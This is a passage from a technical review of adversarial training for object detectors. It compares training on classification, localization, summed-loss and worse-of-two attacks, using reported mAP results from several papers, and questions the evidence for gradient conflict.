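Zhang and Wang give two reasons why an attack on one loss can damage the whole detector. The heads share a backbone, so a perturbation that exploits a weakness there distorts the features that both heads use. Non-maximum suppression then combines the two heads' outputs. Only the shared backbone can explain this experiment, because Zhang and Wang scored the boxes before suppression, but suppression may well add to the damage in mAP. In a separate test, the localization attack cut the undefended detector's mAP from 72.1 to 0.0, and the classification attack cut it to 1.5.

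An experiment by Lébé and colleagues also points to the shared layers. They constrained the backbone and classification head of their detector, but not the box head, and did no adversarial training. The constraint was a Lipschitz constraint, which caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input. With the overall length of the perturbation limited to 3, mAP under the localization attack was 33.2, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary SSD. Since the box head was unconstrained, the gain must have come from the backbone or from steadier class scores. However, mAP on clean images fell from 78.7 to 56.6.

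Localization attacks still lower class scores in at least one adversarially trained detector. Dong and colleagues measured the confidence of boxes from a detector trained with worse-of-two selection, excluding boxes below 0.3. Typical confidence fell from about 0.7 on clean images to about 0.6 under either the classification or the localization attack.

In the linear approximation, a one-step classification attack raises the localization loss only if the attack's inner product with the localization gradient is positive. That product was negative in the four-pixel example, but the harm that classification attacks did to localization in Zhang and Wang's detector suggests that it was positive for a typical image. This is weak evidence against gradient conflict in an undefended detector. In the five-pixel example, each attack harmed the other task even though the cosine between the gradients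 was negative. A budget of 8 may also be too large for the linear approximation. Zhang and Wang compared the attacks with clean images but not with random noise of the same size, so some of the harm could come from any disturbance that large.

### The scatter plot and the map of attacks

Each point in Zhang and Wang's scatter plot stands for one pixel value, and its coordinates are that value's entries in the classification and localization gradients. The two gradients cover different ranges, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign of possible imbalance between the losses. The points also don't lie along the diagonal, which they take as a sign of possible conflict.

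The second inference is too strong. The points all fall on the diagonal only if the two gradients are identical. For example, the gradients (4, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have different ranges and every point lies off the diagonal, yet their cosine is 0.93. If conflict means a negative inner product, points with coordinates of opposite sign must outweigh the rest. Multiplying each point's coordinates and adding up the products would test this on the same data, but Zhang and Wang report no cosine. Their own description is milder than "conflict". They write that the gradients share some common directions "but are not fully aligned".

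The difference in range is probably real, but attacks may not be the cause. *Revisiting the Loss Weight Adjustment in Object Detection* (2021) reports that in ordinary training of detectors that use default boxes, localization often has smaller gradients than classification, and that giving localization the larger weight improved those detectors. Liu and colleagues weighted the two losses equally in SSD, so some imbalance would be unsurprising even without attacks.

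To make the map, Zhang and Wang attacked one clean image many times, starting each attack from a random point in the ε-ball. They plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The classification and localization attacks formed partly overlapping regions. Zhang and Wang took the overlap to reflect the mutual harm, and the separate parts to reflect misaligned gradients.

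This picture is weak evidence. t-SNE distorts larger distances, so the size of a gap between two groups means little, and the map covers only one image. Even a clean separation would not imply a conflict. Suppose two classification attacks from different starting points push 80% of the pixel values the same way, while a classification attack and a localization attack agree on 60%. The two kinds of attack agree more often than chance, but each attack's nearest neighbours are of its own kind, so t-SNE would probably draw two clusters.

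Both pictures also concern input gradients, so they leave open whether the weight gradients disagree during adversarial training.

### Which task is easier to attack

Dong and colleagues found that the classification attack raised the classification loss much more than the localization attack raised the localization loss, and they concluded that the classification part of the detector is less robust. In their example images, the hardened detectors' boxes stayed close to the right place more often than the labels stayed correct.

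The two losses are hard to compare because they have no common unit. If a box's probability for the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its cross-entropy rises by 2.2. If a box slides sideways by a third of its width, the borderline for a correct detection, its smooth L1 loss rises by only 0.056 when offsets are measured in box widths. The classification error then looks about 40 times as large, although either error is roughly enough to spoil a detection. If offsets are measured in tenths of a box width instead, the same slide raises the loss by 2.8, and localization looks like the weaker task. The classification loss also adds up more terms, since it includes negatives.

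A fair comparison of the two attacks needs a common scale, such as mAP. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran both attacks with 20 small steps on several hardened detectors. They trained the two VOC detectors below with worse-of-two selection and the three COCO detectors on the summed-loss attack. The detectors include FCOS, a one-stage detector without default boxes, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer.

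| Detector | Dataset and budget | Clean mAP | mAP under $A_{cls}$ | mAP under $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VOC, 8 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, 8 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, 4 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 |
| FCOS | COCO, 4 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| DN-DETR | COCO, 4 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 |

In every row, the classification attack lowers the score by at least twice as many points as the localization attack, which barely affects DN-DETR. Lébé and colleagues found a similar gap with 40-step attacks and a limit on the overall length of the perturbation. Their SSD trained with worse-of-two selection scored 16.8 under the classification attack and 33.3 under the localization attack. Dong and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds on these benchmarks, though their own comparison of losses could not establish it.

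Part of the gap comes from the lenient overlap threshold in mAP, and a stricter one might narrow it.

The dataset matters too. Lébé and colleagues also tested their constrained detector, without adversarial training, on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, and on LARD, a set of simulated landing approaches where the only task is to find runways. The scores under the classification and localization attacks were:

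- 16.6 and 33.2 on PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes
- 65.3 and 70.4 on KITTI
- 22.4 and 20.3 on LARD

Classification isn't always the weaker task, since localization is slightly weaker on the runway images. These images have only one class, so an attack can't push a detection towards another object label. The runways are also usually very small in the image, so a shift of a few pixels can take a box below the threshold. The budgets and image sizes differ between VOC and the other two sets, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

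Li and colleagues also broke down the errors that the classification attack caused in three hardened detectors on COCO. Most were missed objects or background mistaken for objects. Neither poorly placed boxes nor confusion between object classes was a main source of error. The attack seems to mostly disrupt the detector's decision about whether there is an object at all.

### A third loss, for objectness

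Some detectors make that decision with a separate output. YOLOv4, a one-stage detector, predicts the probability that each box contains any object, called the objectness score. Its total loss is the sum of objectness, localization and classification losses, and the classification loss covers only boxes that contain objects. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each loss of a normally trained YOLOv4 in turn, using KITTI and a set of COCO images with traffic-related classes. The table shows the fall in mAP under ten-step attacks with a budget of 8.

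| Loss under attack | KITTI (clean mAP 80.10) | COCO traffic images (clean mAP 66.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 10.66 | 3.24 |
| Classification | 9.59 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 55.83 | 47.08 |
| Sum of all three | 55.48 | 46.88 |

The classification attack almost destroys an undefended SSD detector, but on YOLOv4 it is about as weak as the localization attack. A likely reason is that SSD treats background as a class, so a classification attack can turn objects into background, which it can't do directly on YOLOv4. This explanation would fit the errors that Li and colleagues found. However, the two detectors differ in many other ways. A direct test would split SSD's classification loss into two parts, one for telling objects from background and one for telling object classes apart, and attack each separately.

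If this explanation is right, calling the contrast in SSD "classification versus localization" is slightly misleading, because much of the apparent weakness in classification would be weakness in detecting that an object is there.

The table also allows a rough check on input disagreement. Attacking the summed loss did slightly less damage than attacking objectness alone, and it did less damage in all sixteen combinations of dataset, method and budget that Choi and Tian tried. The gap was largest for one-step attacks on KITTI, where at a budget of 8 attacking the sum lowered mAP by 22.04 points and attacking objectness alone lowered it by 27.31. The gap nearly vanished with ten steps. Gradients that point in different directions could cause this, but so could the choice of metric, since a summed-loss attack maximizes the total loss and not the fall in mAP.

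Choi and Tian also drew a t-SNE map, for one KITTI image. The classification and localization attacks formed separate regions, and the objectness attacks fell between them, partly overlapping both. They infer that an attack on the classification or localization loss is unlikely to harm the other task too, and that the objectness gradient is more consistent with both. They therefore argue for adding objectness attacks to training, though they concede in a footnote that separate regions don't rule out an attack that harms both tasks. Their map has the same limits as Zhang and Wang's, and they report no cosine either. Different training methods performed best on KITTI and on the COCO images, and Choi and Tian suggest worse misalignment on KITTI as a possible explanation.

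### Disagreement in ordinary training

Even without an attack, detectors give some boxes the right label but a poor position, and others a good position but the wrong label. Zhang, Fromont and colleagues (2020) call this task misalignment in *Localize to Classify and Classify to Localize*. Non-maximum suppression can then keep the wrong box.

They trace the problem to the rule that assigns training targets. A standard detector chooses positives by IoU alone and uses the same ones for both tasks. But of two default boxes with the same IoU, one may cover the most recognizable part of an object while the other takes in part of a neighbouring object. Their method, Mutual Guidance, uses each task's predictions to choose the positives for the other. Default boxes whose predictions locate an object well become positives for classification, and a high score for the correct class raises a box's chance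 of becoming a positive for localization. With five combinations of detector and backbone on PASCAL VOC, this improved the score by about 3 points at an IoU threshold of 0.75 but only about half a point at a threshold of 0.5. Most robustness papers use the 0.5 threshold, so their results would barely reflect the misalignment.

In *TOOD*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021) measured how closely classification quality tracks localization quality in a standard one-stage detector. For each object in COCO, they ranked the detector's 50 most confident predictions by each quality and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which averaged 0.408. Their own detector lets the two heads share more features and favours training boxes that are good at both tasks. It raised the correlation to 0.452 and the detection score, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, from 39.2 to 42.5. The number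 of badly placed boxes, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, fell from 92,677 to 69,013.

A correlation of 0.4 means that the tasks partly agree, as Zhang and Wang's input gradients also seem to. But the correlation describes predictions, not gradients, and two losses can have perfectly compatible gradients even when the best boxes for one task are mediocre for the other.

*Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) argues that training the localization branch pulls the shared backbone's weights away from what suits classification, because classification needs features that stay the same when an object moves, while localization needs features that change with its position. This seems to contradict Girshick's finding that joint training improves accuracy. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that joint training works well with weaker backbones such as VGG16 but becomes a bottleneck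 with stronger ones. SSD uses VGG16 in most of the robustness experiments, so if the hypothesis is right, the conflict on clean images should be mild there.

Zhang and Wang's measurements lack a control for this ordinary disagreement. Showing that adversarial training creates or worsens a conflict would require measuring the same gradients in the same architecture with and without adversarial training. A negative cosine in the adversarially trained detector would be little evidence of this if the normally trained version had the same one.

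### The weight gradients

No study from 2025 or 2026, nor any earlier work on robust detectors, appears to report the cosine between the weight gradients of the classification and localization losses in an adversarially trained detector. Dong and colleagues measured weight gradients, but they compared those from clean images with those from attacked ones. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) makes a similar comparison for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its measure of conflict combines the lengths of the clean and adversarial gradients with one minus their cosine, so it depends on their magnitude as well as their direction. The same measure would work for the gradients of two tasks.

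*FISHER* (2026), a paper on recognizing aquatic species, shows what the missing experiment could look like. Its network classifies an animal and segments the image, using one backbone for both tasks. Throughout training, the researchers computed the cosine between the two tasks' gradients in that backbone and plotted its moving average for two versions of the network. They conclude that classification can interfere with what the segmentation task has learned, and they block some of the classification gradient from reaching the segmentation layers. They did not attack the network. An experiment on a detector would measure the same cosine on clean images, on $A_{cls}$ images and on $A_{loc}$ images. It would also compare the gradient of the total loss on the two kinds of attacked image, which is the comparison that matters most for adversarial training.

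Without such measurements, the next best evidence is how adversarial training affects robustness on each task. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a medical imaging network whose encoder classifies a scan and whose decoder locates the finding. Adversarial training against classification attacks alone also made localization more robust, particularly at small perturbations. Adding localization attacks to the training improved localization robustness further and preserved classification robustness. A strong trade-off would have made at least one of the tasks less robust. The result may not carry over to SSD, because this network is not a box detector and has no default boxes or non-maximum suppression.

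## Training on one attack, on the summed loss, or on the worse of two

The most direct way to look for a robustness trade-off is to train the same detector on different attacks and test every version against both $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$. Zhang and Wang did this in 2019 with four versions, trained on the classification attack, on the localization attack, on the summed-loss attack, and with worse-of-two selection. They concluded that gradient conflict makes the summed loss a poor basis for training, but their scores fit that explanation badly, and one score may be wrong.

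### How worse-of-two selection works

For each image *x* in a batch, the training program goes through these steps:

1. It picks a random starting point $\tilde{x}$ inside the ε-ball.
2. From that point it takes one signed gradient step on each loss and projects both results back into the ball:

$$x_{cls} = \Pi_{S_x}\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{cls}(\tilde{x})\right), \qquad x_{loc} = \Pi_{S_x}\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{loc}(\tilde{x})\right)$$

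3. It computes the total loss, classification plus localization, on both images and keeps the image with the higher total.
4. It averages the total loss of the kept images over the batch and takes an ordinary training step to reduce it.

Clean images never enter the training loss.

The random start makes the attack milder than plain FGSM. With a budget of 8 and a positive gradient sign, if the start moves a pixel by +3, the step takes it to +11 and the projection cuts it back to +8. If the start moves the pixel by −5, it ends at only +3. Over uniformly random starts, a pixel ends up 6 units along the gradient's direction on average, so to first order the attack achieves three quarters of the increase in loss that the budget allows.

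Zhang and Wang see the main advantage in step 2, where each attack follows a single loss without interference from the other task. But step 3 adds the two losses together, which reintroduces magnitude imbalance. If the classification attack typically raises the total by 10 and the localization attack by 2, step 3 selects the classification attack for nearly every image, and the method is almost the same as training on $A_{cls}$. Zhang and Wang don't report how often each attack was selected.

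The method also requires a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues count 23 back-propagations per training step when the attacks have ten steps: ten for each of the two attacks, two for the comparison and one for the update. By the same count, the one-step version needs five, while one-step training on a single attack or on the summed loss needs two.

Later papers don't all describe the same procedure. Zhang and Wang's algorithm takes one step per loss. Dong and colleagues say that they follow its settings but craft their training attacks with 20 steps. Chen and colleagues write that the original paper doesn't give the number of steps, and that they chose the one that came closest to its results. Li and colleagues write the method as a single attack that maximizes

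$$\sum_i \max\{\, \ell_{cls}(i),\; \ell_{loc}(i) \,\}$$

where *i* runs over the objects in the image. This takes the larger loss for each object, whereas Zhang and Wang choose between two finished attacks for the whole image. Scores for "MTD" in different papers may therefore belong to different methods.

### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and Wang used SSD with a VGG16 backbone on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8 for both training and testing. They trained every version from random weights rather than from a network pretrained on image classification. All versions had the same learning-rate schedule and a batch size of 32, so the only intended difference was the attack used to generate the training images. The table shows mAP on clean images and under four attacks, two of which (DAG and RAP) were not used in training.

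| Training images | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{loc}$ | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| $A_{cls}$ | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| $A_{loc}$ | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Summed-loss attack | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on the worse of the two attacks leads clearly under $A_{cls}$ and narrowly under DAG and RAP, but trails by 0.3 points under $A_{loc}$. Training on the summed loss gives the lowest score of the four adversarially trained detectors on clean images, under $A_{cls}$ and under RAP. It scores higher than training on $A_{loc}$ alone when the attack is $A_{loc}$ or DAG.

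These scores are evidence against a strong trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Training on $A_{cls}$ alone raised mAP under $A_{loc}$ from 0.0 to 32.2, and training on $A_{loc}$ alone raised mAP under $A_{cls}$ from 1.5 to 23.7. The detector with the best score under $A_{cls}$ is also within 0.3 points of the best under $A_{loc}$, where it should do poorly if there were a strong trade-off.

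The clean and RAP columns need some caution. An attack should lower a detector's score, but the detector trained on the summed loss scored 40.8 under RAP and 38.7 on clean images. Zhang and Wang also tested the worse-of-two detector on perturbations crafted against other detectors, and it scored between 49.1 and 49.5, above its clean score of 48.0. The likely reason is that these detectors were trained without clean images, so lightly perturbed images resemble their training data more closely than clean ones do. RAP is also a weak test here because SSD has no region-proposal stage for it to target.

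Zhang and Wang repeated the experiment on MS-COCO, testing with a 20-step RAP attack at a budget of 8. For SSD with VGG16, worse-of-two selection raised mAP under attack from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered mAP on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8. Five other combinations of detector and backbone scored 16.4 to 21.6 under attack and 18.0 to 24.7 on clean images. On VOC, five further combinations scored 22.9 to 29.4 under DAG and 39.1 to 48.7 under RAP, while the undefended versions all scored below 9.

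So adversarial training helps many kinds of detector. But for these other detectors and for MS-COCO, Zhang and Wang give scores only for clean training and worse-of-two selection. Training on $A_{cls}$ or on the summed loss might have done just as well. They compared the training attacks on only one architecture and one dataset, and they report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

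### Each single-attack detector does better on the other attack

In the 2019 table, the detector trained on $A_{cls}$ resists $A_{loc}$ better than the one trained on $A_{loc}$ does, scoring 32.2 against 26.5. Similarly, the detector trained on $A_{loc}$ scores higher under $A_{cls}$, 23.7 against 21.8. One would expect each detector to do better against the attack it was trained on. Zhang and Wang remark that training on $A_{loc}$ gives a less robust but more accurate detector, but they don't comment on this reversal.

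The detector trained on $A_{loc}$ has a small lead under $A_{cls}$, which its higher clean accuracy is enough to explain. Both detectors keep about the same share of their clean scores under that attack, 46% and 47%. Under $A_{loc}$, the detector trained on $A_{cls}$ keeps 69% of its clean score and the one trained on $A_{loc}$ keeps 51%, a difference that clean accuracy does not explain.

Training on $A_{cls}$ might protect localization for several reasons. Classification attacks also degrade the predicted boxes, as Zhang and Wang showed by scoring the two tasks separately, so a detector that learns to withstand them should develop more robust shared features. The classification loss covers background boxes as well as objects, so the attack can use more of the image. Finally, mAP depends on the class scores, so steadier scores improve it under any attack.

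None of this explains why training on $A_{cls}$ should protect localization better than training on $A_{loc}$ does. The localization attacks used in training must have been poor for that to happen. A single step may suit the localization loss badly. The slope of the smooth L1 loss shrinks to zero as a predicted box approaches its target, so for a well-placed box the direction of the attack depends on the small error that remains. More steps would let the attack adjust its direction as the error grows. Training on multi-step localization attacks would show whether this is the cause.

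### A second set of scores that is probably not a replication

Chen and colleagues also list an SSD trained on $A_{cls}$ and one trained on $A_{loc}$, under one-step and ten-step attacks. Here are their scores next to those from 2019:

| Training attack | Scores from | Clean | Under $A_{cls}$ | Under $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_{cls}$ | 2019 table | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| $A_{cls}$ | 2021, one step | 46.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
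| $A_{cls}$ | 2021, ten steps | 46.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
| $A_{loc}$ | 2019 table | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| $A_{loc}$ | 2021, one step | 51.9 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| $A_{loc}$ | 2021, ten steps | 51.9 | 14.6 | 27.9 |

Under the ten-step classification attack, the detector trained on $A_{cls}$ leads by 9.0 points, whereas it trailed by 1.9 in 2019. Under the ten-step localization attack, it still leads, by 5.5 points.

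Chen and colleagues probably did not retrain these two detectors, so their results are probably not a replication that overturned half of the original finding. The clean scores match those from 2019 to the last digit for both detectors. Two new detectors would be very unlikely to reproduce both scores exactly, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their own detectors from a pre-trained SSD, while Zhang and Wang trained from scratch. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues write that they re-implemented the methods because no official code was available, but also that they present the "original result" of the two single-attack detectors. They left the cells for DAG and for their own class-wise attack blank in these two rows, although they filled in both for the detectors they trained themselves.

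The scores may come from Zhang and Wang's own plots, which show mAP against the number of attack steps for these two detectors under both attacks. If so, the 2019 and 2021 figures are for the same detectors, and the reversal needs another explanation.

The number of attack steps doesn't explain the discrepancy. Zhang and Wang don't state how many they used for their table, but more steps should lower the scores. Three of the table's four scores are 1.2 to 1.8 points below the ten-step scores, which would fit a test with more than ten steps, such as the 20 they used in other experiments. The fourth, for the detector trained on $A_{loc}$ and tested under $A_{cls}$, is 23.7, which is 9.1 points above the ten-step score. Going by the other three, it should be about 13.

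The detector trained on $A_{loc}$ scores only 17.2 against DAG, which attacks class labels, while the other three hardened detectors score at least 26.4. A detector that weak against DAG would not be expected to beat the one trained on $A_{cls}$ under a classification attack, so the 23.7 may be a mistake, although only testing the original detectors could settle this. If it is, there is no crossover, and training on $A_{cls}$ gives more robustness to both attacks while training on $A_{loc}$ gives higher clean accuracy.

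Dong and colleagues' results table repeats the same 2019 rows, including 23.7. They credit those rows to the original paper, so the table isn't independent confirmation either.

### Does gradient conflict explain the poor result for the summed loss?

Zhang and Wang say that mixing the two tasks in one attack compromises performance "due to the conflicts between the task gradients". Their evidence for the conflict is the scatter plot and the t-SNE map, neither of which shows a negative inner product between the gradients. They also don't report the losses that the summed-loss attack reached during training, so they give no direct evidence that the attack was weak.

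In theory, the attack on the summed loss should have raised the total loss the most of the three, unless the loss curves substantially within the perturbation ball. This holds even where the classification and localization gradients nearly cancel. The summed gradient has small entries there, but the attack uses only their signs and moves every pixel by the full step.

The clean scores also count against the conflict explanation. Training on weak attacks usually leaves a detector accurate on clean images but fragile under attack. The detector trained on the summed loss has the lowest clean score, 8.0 points below the one trained on $A_{cls}$ and 13.2 below the one trained on $A_{loc}$. It isn't unusually fragile relative to that score, since it keeps 47% of it under $A_{cls}$ and 70% under $A_{loc}$, almost exactly what the detector trained on $A_{cls}$ keeps. Its accuracy is low both on clean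 images and under attack, which looks more like the result of an overly harsh training attack, or a run that converged badly, than of an attack whose two halves cancelled out.

There are at least three other explanations for the gap between the summed loss and worse-of-two selection.

If the classification gradient is large enough to dominate the sum, training on the summed loss should give nearly the same detector as training on $A_{cls}$. The two detectors keep similar shares of their accuracy under attack, which fits this prediction well, but their accuracy on clean images differs by 8 points, which does not fit.

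Worse-of-two selection may help because the attacks are crude. One large step from a random point can overshoot and land on an image with a lower loss than intended. Worse-of-two selection partly protects against this by crafting two candidates, measuring their actual losses and keeping the one with the higher loss, whereas the summed-loss attack crafts only one. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from having a second candidate, and adding a second summed-loss attack from a different starting point might work as well.

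Worse-of-two selection may help because it trains the detector on a mixture of classification and localization attacks. One comparison in the 2019 table supports this explanation. Under $A_{cls}$, the worse-of-two detector scores 29.1, while the detector trained only on $A_{cls}$ scores 21.8. Training on a mixture usually reduces robustness to each attack. Tramèr and Boneh's classifiers, trained on two attacks, were a few points worse on each than classifiers trained on that attack alone. Here the worse-of-two detector is 7.3 points better, so either variety helps detectors a great deal or the $A_{cls}$ run went badly.

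### Other comparisons of the same training attacks

Results elsewhere are mixed on whether worse-of-two selection outperforms the summed loss, as it should if gradient conflict made summed-loss attacks unsuitable for training detectors.

Choi and Tian trained YOLOv4 on both clean images and one-step attacks from random starts. The table shows mAP under a ten-step attack on the total loss. Both attacks had a budget of 4.

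| Training attack | KITTI | COCO traffic images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 22.3 |
| Localization | 37.6 | 32.1 |
| Classification | 39.7 | 31.6 |
| Worse of two | 35.9 | 33.2 |
| Summed loss | 40.7 | 33.4 |

Training on the summed loss does better than worse-of-two selection on both datasets, including when the test attacks objectness alone. On KITTI, worse-of-two selection also does worse than training on either single attack. The better single attack to train on depends on the dataset, with classification better for KITTI and localization better for the COCO images.

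This comparison is somewhat unfair to worse-of-two selection because YOLOv4's summed loss and the attacks used for testing both include objectness, while selection chooses only between a classification attack and a localization attack. When Choi and Tian added an objectness attack as a third candidate, selection overtook the summed loss by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Still, their experiment shows that one-step training on a summed loss can work reasonably well, so if crude attacks caused the 2019 result, they must do more damage in SSD than in YOLOv4.

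Chen and colleagues' results are closer to those of 2019. Their SSD trained on the plain summed loss scored 17.3 under ten-step $A_{cls}$ and 31.0 under ten-step $A_{loc}$, while their own worse-of-two version scored 22.1 and 35.1. The two had nearly the same clean score, 46.9 and 46.6, whereas the clean scores in 2019 were 9.3 points apart. The worse-of-two version used a faster form of adversarial training that recycles gradients, so the choice of attack may not be the only difference. Li and colleagues found no real difference between the two methods. On both SSD and Faster R-CNN, summed-loss training and their version of worse-of-two selection scored within 1.5 points of each other on clean images and under both attacks.

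Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, used the same four training attacks, aiming instead for better accuracy on ordinary images and on images with natural corruption such as blur and noise. They trained EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, on clean and attacked images together, with an attack budget of only 1. Each kind of image had its own batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations to a standard range. The scores below are for the three largest detectors they tested, on corrupted COCO images, averaged over strict and lenient overlap thresholds.

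| Training attack | EfficientDet-D3 | EfficientDet-D4 | EfficientDet-D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| Localization | 30.0 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Classification | 30.5 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Summed loss | 30.4 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| Worse of two | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.7 |

Worse-of-two selection scores highest every time, but its lead over the summed loss is only 0.1 to 0.4 points here and 0.2 to 0.5 on clean images. Chen, Xie and colleagues note that the summed loss falls between the two single attacks, and they take this as confirmation that the gradients may conflict. That doesn't follow, because any blend of a better and a worse training attack could land in between even if the gradients agreed perfectly, and on EfficientDet-D4 the summed loss slightly beat both. They also didn't test any of these detectors against an adversarial attack in this comparison, so it has little bearing on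 robustness in Zhang and Wang's sense.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and one could test them with the original detector and dataset. The baseline would be one-step training on the summed loss and one-step worse-of-two selection, with several runs of each to measure how much scores vary by chance. If the gap of 2019 appears again, the next step is to change one thing at a time:

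| Change to the training attack | What it would suggest if the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Rescale the two input gradients to equal length before adding them | Magnitude imbalance |
| Use ten small steps for the summed loss and for worse-of-two selection | Crude attacks |
| Craft two summed-loss attacks from different random starts and keep the one with the higher total loss | The benefit of a second candidate |
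| Choose between $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ by a coin flip for each image | Variety |

The coin flip closes the gap if it performs as well as worse-of-two selection without comparing any losses. The program should also record how often worse-of-two selection picks each attack. If it picks the classification attack 99% of the time, variety is an unlikely explanation.

Testing for conflict itself requires computing the cosine between the two input gradients on each image. This takes little extra compute, since worse-of-two selection already computes both gradients. One detector would train with worse-of-two selection on images where the cosine is negative and on the summed loss everywhere else. A second would use the summed loss where the cosine is negative and worse-of-two selection elsewhere. If conflict weakens summed-loss attacks, the first detector should match full worse-of-two selection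 and the second should do no better than the summed loss. A third detector, trained with the same proportion of images assigned to each method at random, would show whether choosing the method by cosine matters or whether mixing the two methods is enough.

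## Later rules for choosing which attack to train on

Several later methods keep the central step of worse-of-two selection, which is to craft one attack per loss and train on the one that raises the total loss most. They change the candidate attacks or how the detector processes the attacked images. Where the experiments allow a comparison, these changes usually matter more than the selection does.

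### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Zhang and Wang's detectors never trained on clean images and lost a lot of accuracy on them. Chen, Xie and colleagues wanted higher accuracy on clean images, so their method, Det-AdvProp, trains on clean and attacked images together. They adapted it from AdvProp, a method for image classifiers that relies on batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales each channel of activations *h* to

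$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time the network uses running averages of these statistics, collected during training.

Separate statistics are meant to correct for the shift in activations that attacked images cause. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 1 on attacked ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and variance 2. After normalization, the clean images have a mean of −0.71 and the attacked images a mean of +0.71, so the next layer receives two displaced groups. If each kind of image is normalized with its own μ and σ, both have mean 0 and variance 1.

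Det-AdvProp therefore keeps a main set of statistics for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Craft $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ with one signed gradient step each, using the auxiliary statistics.
2. Keep whichever attacked image has the higher total loss.
3. Compute the total loss on the clean image with the main statistics, and on the attacked image with the auxiliary ones.
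4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The finished detector uses only the main set, so it is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The shielding is partial because clean and attacked images still share the convolution weights, and separate statistics won't help if the two kinds of image need different filters.

By the same reasoning, classification and localization attacks might need separate statistics. Chen, Xie and colleagues tried this by adding a third set of statistics and training on both attacked images instead of choosing between them. Accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than with ordinary training on two of three detectors and the same on the third. They suspect that the two auxiliary sets regularize the detector too strongly, so that it underfits the clean images. They went back to one attacked image per clean image, chosen by the maximum rule, which also avoids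 combining two possibly conflicting gradients in one attack.

The experiment with three sets changed both the number of sets and the number of attacked images. If the three losses simply add up, clean images contribute a third of the terms instead of half, which alone could explain the lower accuracy. Training on both attacked images with a single auxiliary set would separate the two effects.

### What the Det-AdvProp ablation supports

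The table shows mAP on clean COCO images for the three largest EfficientDet models in the study, averaged over strict and lenient overlap thresholds. All attacks had a budget of 1.

| Attacked images added to training | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Localization | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Classification | 47.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Summed loss | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Both, with three sets of statistics | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.3 |
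| Worse of two (Det-AdvProp) | 47.6 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

Attacking the summed loss did no better than attacking classification alone. Chen, Xie and colleagues attribute this to gradients that partly cancel, but the same result would occur if one gradient were much larger than the other.

The ablation helps show whether worse-of-two selection wins only because one-step attacks are crude. Chen, Xie and colleagues found that multi-step attacks performed almost the same as one-step attacks, probably because their budgets were so small. This suggests that the loss is close to linear within the perturbation ball, so the one-step attack on the summed loss is already close to the strongest available. Crude attacks are therefore unlikely to explain selection's lead of 0.2 to 0.5 points, which could come from variety in the training images or from chance.

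The treatment of clean images had a larger effect than the choice of attack. Chen, Xie and colleagues also trained EfficientDet-D3 by Zhang and Wang's method, with the budget reduced to 1. The detector scored 45.3 on clean images, 1.5 points below ordinary training and 2.3 below Det-AdvProp. Both methods choose between attacks by the same rule, so the 2.3 points must come mostly from the clean images and the separate statistics. Selecting the attack improved the same detector's score by only 0.5 points over using the summed loss.

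Chen, Xie and colleagues' main reported gains, 1.1 mAP on COCO and 3.8 under natural distortions, include the effect of AutoAugment, a set of image transformations found by automated search. Det-AdvProp alone gained 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean images and 0.8 to 2.7 on distorted ones. Because it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, they also ran ordinary training for three times as long. That raised D3 from 46.8 to 47.0 mAP on clean images, still 0.6 below Det-AdvProp, and did not improve results on distorted ones.

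The size of the network affects which attacks help. For the three smallest EfficientDets, training on attacks that maximize the loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Chen, Xie and colleagues switched to milder attacks that push the detector towards random wrong labels, and these raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

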